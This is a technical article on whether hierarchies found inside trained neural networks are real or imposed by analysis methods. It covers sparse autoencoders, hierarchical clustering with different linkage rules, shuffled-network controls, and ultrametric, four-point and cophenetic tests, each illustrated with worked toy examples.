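# Testing Whether Trained Neural Networks Contain Hierarchies or Analysts Impose Them

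## What a claim of hierarchy says

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic until the outputs match a large set of examples. Nobody writes the concepts "bird" or "animal" into the program, but researchers who look inside trained networks report finding such concepts, often arranged in a hierarchy with "bird" under "animal" and "animal" under "organism". These reports rest on quite different measurements, and some of the hierarchies would have appeared whatever the network had learned. Anyone judging such a report therefore has to settle first what "hierarchical" means in it.

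### Units, directions, features and a reference tree

Each layer of a network consists of units, and each unit outputs one number for each input. The numbers from one layer form a vector, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. A concept need not correspond to any one unit, so many researchers look for concept directions, which are vectors in the representation space that stand for a concept.

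*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) makes this idea exact for the last step of a language model. By then, the model has condensed the text so far into one context vector. The unembedding matrix holds one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model can output, and the probability of a token grows with the exponential of the dot product between its vector and the context vector. Under the paper's definition, a direction represents "animal" if adding any positive amount of it to the context vector makes an animal word more probable and changes nothing else. For example, it must not change the probability of mammals relative to birds, or of French relative to English.

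Finding a concept direction this way requires someone to name the concept in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without a list of concepts. An SAE is a separate, shallow network that researchers train on the representations of the network under study. Its encoder turns a representation x into a long list of activations f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x as a weighted sum, b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …, where b is a constant vector. Training reduces the squared error of this reconstruction, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of non-zero activations small. Each entry in the resulting dictionary is a feature, which has an activation on every input and a decoder direction d that it adds to the reconstruction when active. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the inputs that activate it and giving it a name such as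 "weekdays". *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa et al., 2025) states the hypothesis behind the design, which is that a representation is a sum of a few directions from a very large set of nearly perpendicular ones. The standard training objective does not include parent-child relations between features.

The usual reference hierarchy for English words is WordNet, a database that lexicographers built by hand. It groups synonyms into sets called synsets, one for each concept, and connects the synsets with pointers (Miller, 1995, *WordNet*). The relevant pointer means "is a kind of" and leads from sugar maple to maple, from maple to tree and from tree to plant.

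### Four claims

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) uses seven concepts as a running example: organism at the top, animal and plant below it, bird and fish below animal, and tree and flower below plant. Someone who calls a network hierarchical with respect to these concepts may be making any of the following claims.

(a) Similarities fit a tree diagram. "Bird" and "fish" are closer to each other than either is to "tree" or "flower", and a tree diagram can reproduce the distances.

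(b) Activations nest. Whenever the feature for bird is active, so is the feature for animal, though animal may be active without bird.

(c) The vector for the child (e.g. bird) equals the vector for the parent (e.g. animal) plus a part that is independent of the parent's vector.

(d) The computation uses the parent. When the model infers something about birds from a fact about animals, it uses an internal state that represents that a bird is an animal.

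The tree-fit claim requires that, for any three of the lowest items, the two largest of their three distances be equal. Distances that meet this condition are called ultrametric, and those in real networks meet it only roughly. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) offers typical evidence. It describes how an image classifier's representations concentrate in peaks of high density. A dendrogram, or merge tree, of the peaks in the last layer closely resembles a zoological taxonomy.

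Nesting is usually measured by activation coverage, the share of the child's active inputs on which the parent is also active. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) note in *Tree SAE* that earlier work accepted a pair as parent and child once this share passed a chosen threshold. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) uses artificial data in which nesting is perfect, because the child's on-off variable is the product of the parent's and one of its own.

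The refinement claim is about geometry. In Park and colleagues' version, the vector for bird minus the vector for animal must be perpendicular to the vector for animal. Claim (d) is about what happens when the model runs. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) show what testing it involves. They tell a model that dogs are "daxable", an invented property, and ask whether corgis are. Then they search the activations for a part that encodes whether the second noun is a kind of the first, overwrite it with the value from a prompt about other nouns, and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

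These claims can hold together. Let o, a, p, b, f, t and w be perpendicular vectors of length one, and set

- organism = o, animal = o + a, plant = o + p
- bird = o + a + b, fish = o + a + f
- tree = o + p + t, flower = o + p + w

Bird minus animal is b, which is perpendicular to o + a, so the refinement claim is true for this pair, as it is for every other parent and child. The squared distance is 2 between bird and fish and between tree and flower, and 4 between either animal and either plant. In any three of these four lowest concepts, the two largest distances are equal, so the similarities of the four fit a tree exactly.

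If those four vectors stay the same but the network's vector for "animal" is a different unit vector q, perpendicular to all the others, the distances among bird, fish, tree and flower do not change, and clustering them draws the same tree as before. But the dot product of bird minus q with q is −1, where refinement requires 0. Such a mismatch is plausible, because the analyst labels a branch point in a dendrogram of birds and fish "animal", and the dendrogram gives no reason to think that the network has a vector for that concept.

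Nesting and refinement don't always occur together in real SAEs. Cao and colleagues describe a feature that fires mainly on time words such as "today" and "morning". By activation coverage, it is a perfect parent of a feature that fires on "Republican" and "Democrat", because it has small, spurious activations on those words and coverage counts anything above zero. When they trained a linear classifier to find the direction that marks the political words, the time feature's vector matched that direction far less well than it matched the directions of two genuine sub-cases of time. Refinement can also occur without nesting. In the toy example, an SAE can rebuild bird from two entries, o + a and b, or from the single entry o + a + b, which is sparser. If the SAE learns the single entry, its animal feature doesn't fire on birds, an effect known as feature absorption. Coverage then drops to zero,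 although the network's own vectors still refine one another perfectly.

Similarity and use of the parent also lead to different predictions, though less often. On a scale that Rodriguez and colleagues took from human odd-one-out judgements, an eagle scores 0.95 for similarity to "bird", a bee 0.92 and a penguin 0.82. A model that extends a property of birds by similarity alone should extend it to the bee before the penguin, while one that relies only on the fact that a penguin is a bird should do the reverse. The two procedures agree on eagles and cabinets (0.08), so tests on obvious examples cannot distinguish them.

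### Where a tree can come from

Even when the measurement is sound, a tree may come from something other than the network, most immediately the algorithm that built it. Hierarchical clustering returns a dendrogram for any table of distances, and other procedures also produce trees by design. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the probabilities that a model gives to each emotion word over many prompts, calculates how far one emotion in each pair implies the other, and builds a directed tree from the results. The same procedure, applied to wine aromas with 1,260 prompts to Llama 405B, gave groups that match recognised aroma categories. That match is evidence about the model, but the tree structure is not, because the procedure was designed to produce a tree.

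The training objective of the analysis tool can also determine, less visibly, whether the tool finds one feature for a family or a separate feature for each member. Suppose that k children of one parent are active at once, that each consists of the parent's direction plus a private perpendicular part of length α, and that an SAE's objective adds a penalty λ for each active feature. Coding each child separately gives a penalty of kλ and no error. Coding them all by one shared direction gives a penalty of λ and an error of kα². The shared direction has the lower total when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), a boundary that *HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) derives. With bird and fish both active and α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5. At a penalty of 0.4 the objective favours two separate features, and at 0.6 it favours one feature for the family, even though the network under study is the same.

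Some tools go further and build in the hierarchy. The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues sets a child's activation to zero whenever its assigned parent is off, so the nesting of assigned pairs is guaranteed before training starts. Costa and colleagues pick features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. What remains is always perpendicular to the feature just chosen, which encourages perpendicular levels. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes its design as one that "bakes in" the hierarchy of concepts. Whatever a design enforces cannot be evidence for the hierarchy, although such a tool may well recover a real hierarchy that a standard SAE breaks up.

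Hierarchy can also come from the analyst's labels. Park and colleagues assign to each synset all the words of its descendants, so the words for "mammal" are a subset of the words for "animal" before anyone examines the model. Such labels are not a problem if the analyst checks what they contribute to the result. *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* (2026) does this for an image classifier and CIFAR-100, an image dataset whose classes are already sorted into 20 superclasses. It tests whether the classifier's errors concentrate at particular depths of that tree more than they do for 1,000 trees of the same shape with the classes shuffled among the leaves. After training, they did. With random weights, the known tree was no better than the shuffled ones (p = 0.73), so the labels alone cannot have produced the result.

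The two remaining possibilities, the training data and the network's own mechanism, are the hardest to tell apart. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) planted a tree in the training data. They invented eight entities with nonsense names, placed them at the ends of a three-level binary tree and gave each branching point two properties shared by everything below it. They then trained models from the open Pythia and OLMo 2 families on ordinary text mixed with sentences stating that a given entity had a given property. No sentence stated the categories. After this training, clustering recovered the planted tree exactly from the representations of one OLMo 2 model and almost exactly from those of a small Pythia model. Clustering the same names in the same models before this training had also produced dendrograms, but they did not match the planted tree. The clustering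 algorithm had therefore created those earlier trees, whereas the later ones came from the data, though each published dendrogram shows only one random seed.

The planted tree also affected behaviour. A property taught for an entity's nearest sibling became more probable for that entity than properties taught for entities in other categories. This difference vanished when Sobotka and colleagues left the shared properties out of the training text.

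Such a tree is present in the activations, other people can recover it, and it helps predict what the model will infer. But it does not establish that the network has any machinery for hierarchy. Entities with the same properties require similar predictions, and training can produce these by giving the entities similar vectors. Something learned about one entity then also affects predictions about others with similar vectors. This process does not require the network to represent the category itself or compute whether one thing is a kind of another. Nava and Wyart reach the same conclusion about ordinary words. Words that are close in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text, and vectors that encode only this co-occurrence already separate animals from plants, then birds from fish. The network might also have a special mechanism for "is a kind of", but the geometry would look much the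 same without one, so evidence for the mechanism has to come from intervention.

### Structures that resemble a tree

In a tree, every item has at most one parent. WordNet is not quite a tree, and Miller says only that there is "usually" one parent. In *Resolving Multiple Hyperonymy*, Koeva and Hristov (2023) found 1,421 exceptions among the 82,114 noun synsets in version 3.0, nearly all with two parents and one with five. These are less than 2% of the noun synsets, but one of them is "person", which is a kind of organism and also a kind of causal agent, and every synset below "person" inherits both lines of descent. "Spoon" falls under both cutlery and container. Such a structure is called a directed acyclic graph, in which links run from specific to general, never in a circle, and an item may have several parents. Anyone who needs a tree has to remove links. Nava and Wyart keep the parents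 that place words as deep as possible below the root, which is a reasonable rule but not the only one. A network that had learned both facts about spoons would then score worse against the pruned reference than a network that had learned only the fact that was kept.

Flat clusters can also pass the ultrametric test. Without a and p, the toy vectors for bird, fish, tree and flower all lie at squared distance 2 from one another, and they pass trivially because the distances are equal. The tree that fits them has a root and four branches, with no animal or plant level in between. Clustering software that merges two groups at a time will still join them in some order, and in real data that order would depend on noise. A claim that similarities fit a tree is therefore not very informative unless it specifies which levels of the tree the data support.

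Crossed attributes are the more serious alternative to a hierarchy. Suppose a water lily replaces the flower, and two perpendicular vectors of length one describe the items, with u separating animals from plants and v separating land from water. Bird is u + v, fish is u − v, tree is −u + v and lily is −u − v. The squared distances are 4 from bird to fish, 4 from bird to tree and 8 from fish to tree. The two largest are unequal, so no hierarchical tree fits. Another sign of crossed attributes is that the step from bird to fish is identical to the step from tree to lily, whereas in the toy tree the refinements of animals are unrelated to those of plants. But if u is three times as long as v, the three squared distances become 4, 36 and 40. The two largest are then nearly equal, so a hierarchical tree almost fits, and a dendrogram will show a clean division into animals and plants with two members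 each.

Hierarchy can also mean a relation between parts and wholes, rather than between broad categories and narrower ones. Deep networks are often called hierarchical in this sense because early layers respond to simple patterns, such as edges, and later layers combine these into shapes and objects. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) belongs to the work on this kind of hierarchy, which studies how networks learn data with a compositional structure and how features build up from layer to layer. The two senses are easy to confuse because a taxonomy can also appear gradually across layers. In the image classifier of *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, some density peaks at layer 148 still hold groups of similar classes, and by layer 152 there is roughly one peak for each class. The broad groups appear in earlier layers than the narrow ones, but they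 are not parts that the network combines to form the narrow ones.

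## Building a tree of units, and what clustering always returns

The most direct way to look for a tree in a network is to group its units by similarity and then group those groups. The standard method is agglomerative clustering, which has five steps.

1. Describe each unit by a vector. Its entries may be the unit's activations on a set of inputs, its weights, or its correlations with other quantities.
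2. Compute the distance between every two vectors. A common choice is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between two units' activations.
3. Merge the two closest units into a cluster and record their distance as the height of the merge.
4. Use a linkage rule to compute the distance from the new cluster to every other cluster.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a single cluster remains.

Each merge lowers the number of clusters by one, so clustering n units always takes n − 1 merges and produces a complete dendrogram, even from random numbers. Evidence that a network is hierarchical therefore has to come from the order and heights of the merges, which depend on the linkage rule as well as on the network.

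### Five units on a line

Suppose each unit's vector has only one entry, and five units lie at 0, 1, 2.1, 3.3 and 4.6. The gaps between neighbours are 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, so no gap stands out. Four common linkage rules give the following trees.

| Linkage rule | Distance between two clusters | Merge heights | Last two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Smallest distance between members | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 0, 1, 2.1, 3.3 against 4.6 |
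| Complete | Largest distance between members | 1, 1.2, 2.5, 4.6 | 0, 1 against 2.1, 3.3, 4.6 |
| Average | Mean distance between members | 1, 1.2, 1.9, 2.83 | 0, 1 against 2.1, 3.3, 4.6 |
| Ward | Increase in squared error | 0.5, 0.72, 2.41, 9.63 | 0, 1 against 2.1, 3.3, 4.6 |

All four rules first merge the units at 0 and 1. Under single linkage, the unit at 2.1 is 1.1 from that cluster, so it joins next, and the other two follow one at a time. Under complete linkage, the same unit is 2.1 from the cluster, because distance is measured to the farthest member. It merges instead with the unit at 3.3, which is closer. The unit at 4.6 then joins this pair, leaving one cluster of two units and one of three.

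Complete linkage splits the units at the gap of 1.1, the second smallest of the four, yet an analyst who saw only the dendrogram might well report two families of units. Moving the third unit only from 2.1 to 1.9 changes the split, because complete linkage then groups it with the units at 0 and 1, leaving two units in the other group. Single linkage cuts at the largest gap, but that gap is hardly larger than the others.

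Ward's rule makes the split look even more convincing. At each step it merges the two clusters whose union least increases the total squared distance between units and their cluster means. For clusters of sizes m and n, the increase is mn/(m + n) times the squared distance between the two means. In the example, the last merge contributes 9.63 of the final total of 13.26, so dividing the line into two groups "explains" 73% of the variance. The factor mn/(m + n) grows with cluster size, from 0.5 for two single units to 1.2 for two units against three, so long branches near the top of a Ward dendrogram partly reflect the size of the clusters.

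When a tree built with average linkage is cut at a chosen height, some units in the same cluster can be farther apart than that height. For example, the last three units join at height 1.9, although two of them are 2.5 apart. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) uses average linkage to cluster attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information between positions in a text. It cuts the tree at a distance of 0.50 and notes that some pairs within a cluster may be less similar than the cut suggests. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) uses merge heights to compare trees through the cophenetic correlation, which is high when two dendrograms join the same pairs at similar heights.

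### Two early trees of hidden units

In *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, Watanabe (2018) applied Ward's rule to the hidden units (those between input and output) of small trained networks. One network recognised handwritten digits in 14 × 14 pixel images from MNIST, a standard dataset. Each unit's vector held the unit's correlation with each of the 196 pixels and 10 outputs. A second network predicted the prices of taro, radish and carrot from their prices over the previous 36 months.

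Before clustering, Watanabe treated two units with exactly opposite correlations as having the same role. An algorithm picked units at random and reversed the signs of a unit's vector if this brought it closer to the rest. This step is reasonable, but it lowered the dendrogram's merge heights, which therefore partly reflect this choice.

Watanabe read the digit tree at 4, 8 and 16 clusters. At the coarsest level, one cluster responded to dark pixels in the shape of a 6 and light pixels in the shape of a 7, and correlated positively with the output "6" and negatively with "7". Another cluster favoured "2" and "6" over "0", "4" and "9", and divided into three at the next level. One of the three then divided into a cluster with almost the same role as its parent and a cluster whose correlations with every output were below 0.2. That last split seems to separate units only by how strongly they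 are involved, whereas a hierarchy of functions would need the two parts to do different things. Similarly, one of three sub-clusters in the price tree correlates only weakly with all the outputs.

Watanabe did not cluster an untrained network, shuffle the data or try a second linkage rule. The untrained network is the most important missing control, because neighbouring pixels in MNIST are correlated and units with random weights would inherit some of that pattern. Watanabe acknowledged that there is no criterion for choosing the best clustering and left statistical evaluation to future work. The tree is a readable summary of what the units correlate with, but it remains open whether its levels belong to the trained network.

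The earlier study *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared separately trained networks, a control that Watanabe's study lacks. The researchers trained four copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, varying only the random starting weights. For two of the copies, they learned a sparse linear map that predicts each first-layer unit in one copy from a few units in the other, 4.7 on average. They then clustered all 192 first-layer units, 96 from each copy, using average linkage with the prediction weights as similarities. The procedure made 191 merges, as it must for 192 units. Most of the lowest clusters paired one unit from each copy, and some slightly larger ones held four units from each.

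This mixing of the copies is limited evidence that they learned similar things. The table that Li and colleagues clustered holds prediction weights for pairs of units from different copies, but zero for any two different units from the same copy. Two single units from the same copy therefore cannot merge with each other while any positive similarity remains elsewhere in the table. The accuracy of the predictions is better evidence, and it does not require a tree.

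For the second layer, with 256 units in each copy, the same researchers built a tree from the top down. They divided the units of both copies into 100 groups by their correlations, then split any group with more than about 12 units, which gave 113 groups. One group held three units from each copy that respond to red and magenta objects. The groups may be real, but this tree branches wherever a group was too large, whether or not the group contained distinct subgroups.

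The comparison between copies also shows that a tree of units is hard to replicate. In the first layer, 17% of the units in one copy did not correlate above 0.5 with any unit in the other, and in the fourth layer 92% did not. A dendrogram from one training run may therefore have leaves that do not exist in the next.

### Similar in what respect

Both studies needed a measure of similarity between units before they could cluster them. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) tested how much the clusters depend on the choice of measure. They trained 270 small networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. They also analysed 500 untrained networks.

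Two of their measures are upstream, based on how the input drives the units. One is the covariance of two units' activations, and the other measures whether the same small changes in the input affect both. Two more are downstream, based on whether two units affect the network's output in the same way and how they jointly affect its error. Each measure had a raw and a normalised version, for a total of eight. For each version, an algorithm searched for the flat division into groups with the highest modularity, which is how far similarity within groups exceeds what the units' average similarities would predict.

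Lange and colleagues had expected the eight versions to agree. The upstream measures largely agreed with one another, as did the downstream ones, but the two families grouped units differently. So a layer has no single grouping for a dendrogram to recover. The agreement among upstream measures emerged with training, but much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in the untrained networks. Agreement between two similar measures is therefore easily mistaken for confirmation that training produced the groups.

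Watanabe's vectors have many more entries for inputs than for outputs, with 196 and 10 in the digit network and 108 and 3 in the price network. Ward's rule adds up squared differences over all the entries, so the inputs can easily dominate. That would explain why the three top clusters in the price tree had similar correlations with the outputs but differed in which months of the input they used, a result Watanabe found interesting.

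Using units as leaves is also open to question. If x and y are independent signals with equal variance, two units that output x + y and x − y are uncorrelated, and each carries both signals. Clustering the units cannot separate x from y, although adding and subtracting their outputs recovers the signals as 2x and 2y.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found this situation in trained networks. They studied recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, that had learned 11 cognitive tasks. For two of the tasks, they looked for one part of the network whose removal harms only the first task and another whose removal harms only the second. In networks with one type of unit (tanh), removing sets of units gave a separation score of 0.00. Rotating the representation and then removing groups of directions raised the score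 to 0.37, and using a more general linear map raised it to 0.47. In networks with another type of unit (softplus), removing sets of units gave 0.59. Failing to find separate groups of units therefore doesn't show that a network has no separate parts. But the researchers used the task labels to find their directions, so their method doesn't directly supply leaves for an unsupervised tree.

### Trained networks against random and shuffled ones

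*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) centres on the controls missing from Watanabe's study and notes their absence from earlier work. Using only the weights, Filan and colleagues treated each network as a graph, with units as nodes and the absolute values of weights as connection strengths, and divided it into 12 flat groups. They scored each division by its normalised cut, or n-cut, which is the sum over all 12 groups of the share of a group's connection strength that leads outside it. A low score means the groups are well separated.

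They compared the trained networks with freshly initialised ones to test whether training changed anything. They also compared each trained network with 50 copies (100 for the ImageNet networks) in which the weights within each layer had been shuffled. Shuffling preserves the number of strong and weak weights but not their arrangement, so a network that clusters better than its shuffled copies has groups that its distribution of weights cannot explain.

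The answer varied with the type of network and how the researchers trained it. The table shows some of the results. They pruned every network in the table except ResNet-50, removing the weakest weights until 90% of all weights were gone. They also trained some of the pruned networks with dropout, which switches off random units, or with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero.

| Network and training data | Extra training method | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled (mean) | Networks that beat all shuffles |
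|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | None | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | None | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | None | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | As published | 4.125 | 4.185 | 1 of 1 |

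The first row is a clear statistical result, but the groups are not sharply separated. Dividing the scores by 12 shows that, on average, 74% of a group's connection strength leads outside it, against 77% in the shuffled copies. The L1 row casts some doubt on Watanabe's tree, because Watanabe also trained with an L1 penalty. However, a tree of correlations could still be sound even where the weights do not form groups.

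The reason units form groups matters as much as the fact that they do. Lange and colleagues found that dropout raises modularity because it makes units near-copies of one another, presumably so that one can replace another that is switched off. A cluster of near-copies is a real feature of the network but a poor candidate for a category with members.

Filan and colleagues also trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels, and none of them beat its shuffles. With 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten beat their shuffles by about as much as networks trained on real digits. This data has no categories, so it has no hierarchy to learn. Beating a shuffle therefore shows that a network has learned something, but what it learned may not be hierarchical.

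### From groups to levels

A network can pass all these tests and still have no hierarchy, because dividing units into groups doesn't establish how the groups relate. For example, 60 units might form six groups of ten, with a distance of 1 between units in the same group and 5 between units in different groups. Single, complete and average linkage all make 54 merges at height 1 and five at height 5. The groups are distinct, but the order of the last five merges is arbitrary, as with the flat vectors for bird, fish, tree and flower. Suppose the six groups instead form three pairs, with a distance of 3 between the two groups in a pair. The tree then has a real middle level, with 54 merges at height 1, three at 3 and two at 5.

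A claim of nesting therefore needs separate evidence at each level that the groups within a branch are closer to one another than to groups outside it, by more than noise would produce. The finer groups must also lie inside the coarser ones when an analyst finds the two independently. Agglomerative clustering cannot test this second requirement because it always produces nested groups.

Filan and colleagues repeated their test with other numbers of groups on 40 pruned fully connected networks, using 320 shuffles for each. With four groups, 37 of the networks beat all their shuffles, and with seven groups all 40 did. With two groups, none did, so the test does not support the first split of a binary tree for these networks. The results at four and seven groups do not show two levels of a hierarchy, because each of the seven groups need not fit inside one of the four.

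The same gap appears in recent work on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped the units of Qwen2.5 models into modules of units that are active on the same prompts. They ran the method separately for 10, 15 and 20 modules and reported a "function hierarchy". The 10-module run had a module for algorithmic programming, while the 20-module run had narrower ones, such as code analysis and debugging. But their evidence is a comparison of plots and of module names derived from a language model's summaries. A direct test would count how many units of each narrow module come from a single broad one and compare that with the overlap expected by chance.

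The modules' smaller size is also a reason to expect narrower names. Going from 10 modules to 20 halves their average size, and the method favors modules of similar size, so broad modules have to shrink. Usefulness doesn't single out one division either. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier identified a prompt's category with 81% accuracy from the average activity of the 20 modules, and with 79% accuracy from that of 20 clusters built with Ward's rule.

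In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) offer much stronger evidence for groups but make no claim about levels. Using ten million prompts, they linked units of Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly influence the same predictions, and searched for communities at six resolutions. They then switched units off to test the communities. One community of six units makes the model favour words that begin with a vowel when the previous word is "an". Removing all six disrupts most of these predictions. Keeping the six and removing nearly all the other units of the same kind in the same six layers largely preserves the predictions. On 10.3% of new prompts, at least one community accounted for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline.

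No single resolution reached more than 5.7%, so the results partly differ between resolutions. Shilov and colleagues pooled these results instead of connecting them into a tree. They also point out that each search puts a unit into only one community, which "need not reflect the model's organization". A dendrogram has the same restriction at every height.

Other recent studies do draw trees. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Organized Attention* (2025) organises the attention heads of two transformers with an algorithm that always outputs a tree. *CSP-Atlas* (2026) clusters constructs of the programming language Python by the units that a small transformer uses for each, and describes a "four-tier hierarchy". Its clearest cluster holds six statements, among them "import", "break" and "pass", which share little except that each is complete without a nested block of code. This attractive reading came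 after the tree, and any six items usually have some property in common. It would be more convincing if it predicted where constructs outside the original analysis fall.

The most thoroughly controlled of these trees also has tasks, not units, as its leaves. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) gave six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of units mattered most, then clustered the tasks by how many of these units they shared. On average, tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these units, while tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. Disabling one task's units lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. In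 GPT-2, an older and weaker model that cannot do the reasoning tasks, the tasks split only into language and everything else, so prompt wording alone is unlikely to explain the four groups.

The clustering matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. The index compares the clusters from one cut through the tree with the four domain labels, so it doesn't depend on how the four branches join above that cut. Showing that the three kinds of reasoning form their own branch would require evidence that they share more units with one another than with language.

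## Testing a tree against chance and against other structures

Testing how the branches of a tree join, and not only whether they match known categories, takes two steps. An analyst first measures how far the distances depart from those of a perfect tree, then checks whether random data, or data with some other structure, would score as well. The second step matters more because data with no hierarchy often score very well.

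### Measuring the fit

The strictest condition is the ultrametric inequality. For any three items x, y and z,

d(x, z) ≤ max{d(x, y), d(y, z)}.

This restates the rule that the two longest of the three distances must be equal. Distances between the leaves of a rooted tree meet the condition if all the leaves lie at the same depth, but they usually fail it once the items include parents. In the toy vectors for organism, animal and bird, the squared distance between two concepts is the number of links between them. It is 1 from organism to animal, 1 from animal to bird and 2 from organism to bird. The two largest values, 2 and 1, are unequal, so these vectors fail the condition.

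The four-point condition allows leaves at any depth. For four items w, x, y and z, it compares three sums:

d(w, x) + d(y, z), d(w, y) + d(x, z) and d(w, z) + d(x, y).

The four-point test requires the two largest of the three sums of paired distances to be equal. *A note on generalized four-point inequality* (2024) sets out Buneman's criterion, that a finite set of distances passes for every four items exactly when some tree reproduces the distances as path lengths. Every ultrametric passes. For organism, animal, bird and tree, the squared distances give 1 + 4 = 5, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 1 = 3, so the toy hierarchy passes with its parents included. With ordinary distances, which are the square roots, the sums become 3, 3.15 and 2.41, and the same hierarchy narrowly fails. An analyst should therefore say which distance a four-point test used. Taking square roots doesn't affect whether distances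 satisfy the ultrametric inequality, because equal distances stay equal and the rest stay in order.

The usual measure of how far real distances miss the four-point condition is Gromov hyperbolicity, written δ. Chatterjee and Sloman (2019), in *Average Gromov hyperbolicity and the Parisi ansatz*, define it through the Gromov product,

(x, y)_w = ½[d(x, w) + d(y, w) − d(x, y)],

which in a tree is the length of path that x and y share on the way to w. Then δ is the smallest number for which

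(x, y)_w ≥ min{(x, z)_w, (y, z)_w} − δ

for every choice of four items. This comes to the same thing as taking the gap between the two largest four-point sums, halving it, and finding the worst case.

A square with sides of length s has δ ≈ 0.41s. *Learning phylogenetic trees as hyperbolic point configurations* (2021) uses ever larger squares to show that δ has no upper limit in flat space. To compare data on different scales, *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) divides 2δ by the diameter, the largest distance in the data. The resulting score ranges from 0, for a tree, to 1. Vectors compared by Euclidean distance can score at most 2 − √2, or about 0.59, which is a square's score, so 0.5 is close to the worst possible result. Dividing by the diameter also makes the score sensitive to outliers. Adding one point at a distance of 100 from a square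 of side 1 lowers the score from 0.59 to less than 0.01, though the square is no more like a tree than before.

A small δ doesn't guarantee that a large set of items fits a tree well. Chatterjee and Sloman quote a theorem of Ghys and de la Harpe that up to 2^k + 2 items fit a tree with errors of at most 2kδ. For 1,026 items, k is 10, so the errors may reach 20δ. If δ is 1% of the diameter, some distances in that tree could be wrong by 20% of the diameter, and no theorem can give a bound that doesn't grow with the number of items. Chatterjee and Sloman therefore study an average version of δ, which a single bad set of items barely affects. They prove that if this average is small enough, some tree fits most pairs well, however many items there are, but their proof doesn't give a usable threshold.

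The cophenetic correlation measures the fit of one particular dendrogram. If t(i, j) is the height at which the dendrogram joins items i and j, and bars denote averages over all pairs, it equals

Σ[d(i, j) − d̄][t(i, j) − t̄] / √(Σ[d(i, j) − d̄]² · Σ[t(i, j) − t̄]²).

The *cophenetic* manual page for the statistical language R gives the common advice that a dendrogram is arguably an appropriate summary if this correlation is high, and otherwise only describes the algorithm's output. The table shows the results of the three tests on small examples, using average linkage for the last column.

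| Data | Ultrametric | Four-point | Cophenetic correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, fish, tree and flower, nested in animal and plant | Pass | Pass | 1 |
| The same four with no animal or plant level | Pass | Pass | Undefined (all distances equal) |
| Five units on a line, at 0, 1, 2.1, 3.3 and 4.6 | Fail | Pass | 0.61 |
| Four items with two crossed attributes | Fail | Fail | 0.98 |

The line passes the four-point test because a path is a tree without side branches. A network that ranked animals only by size would also pass, even if it represented no taxonomy. The last row is more worrying because the data fail both exact conditions but still produce a correlation that most analysts would consider good.

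### High scores without a hierarchy

The four items in that row are the earlier bird, fish, tree and water lily, with an animal-plant difference of 2 and a land-water difference of 1. They form a rectangle with these distances:

- bird to fish and tree to lily: 1
- bird to tree and fish to lily: 2
- bird to lily and fish to tree: √5 ≈ 2.236

Average linkage merges bird with fish and tree with lily, both at height 1. It then joins the two pairs at 2.118, the mean of the other four distances. The dendrogram replaces the distances 2 and 2.236 with 2.118 and reproduces the rest exactly, which is why the correlation is 0.98. Yet nothing in these data is nested, and habitat would be the top split if its effect were larger. For data like these, the cophenetic correlation measures how much one attribute outweighs the other. It is 0.50 when the effects are equal and 0.998 when they are 3 and 1.

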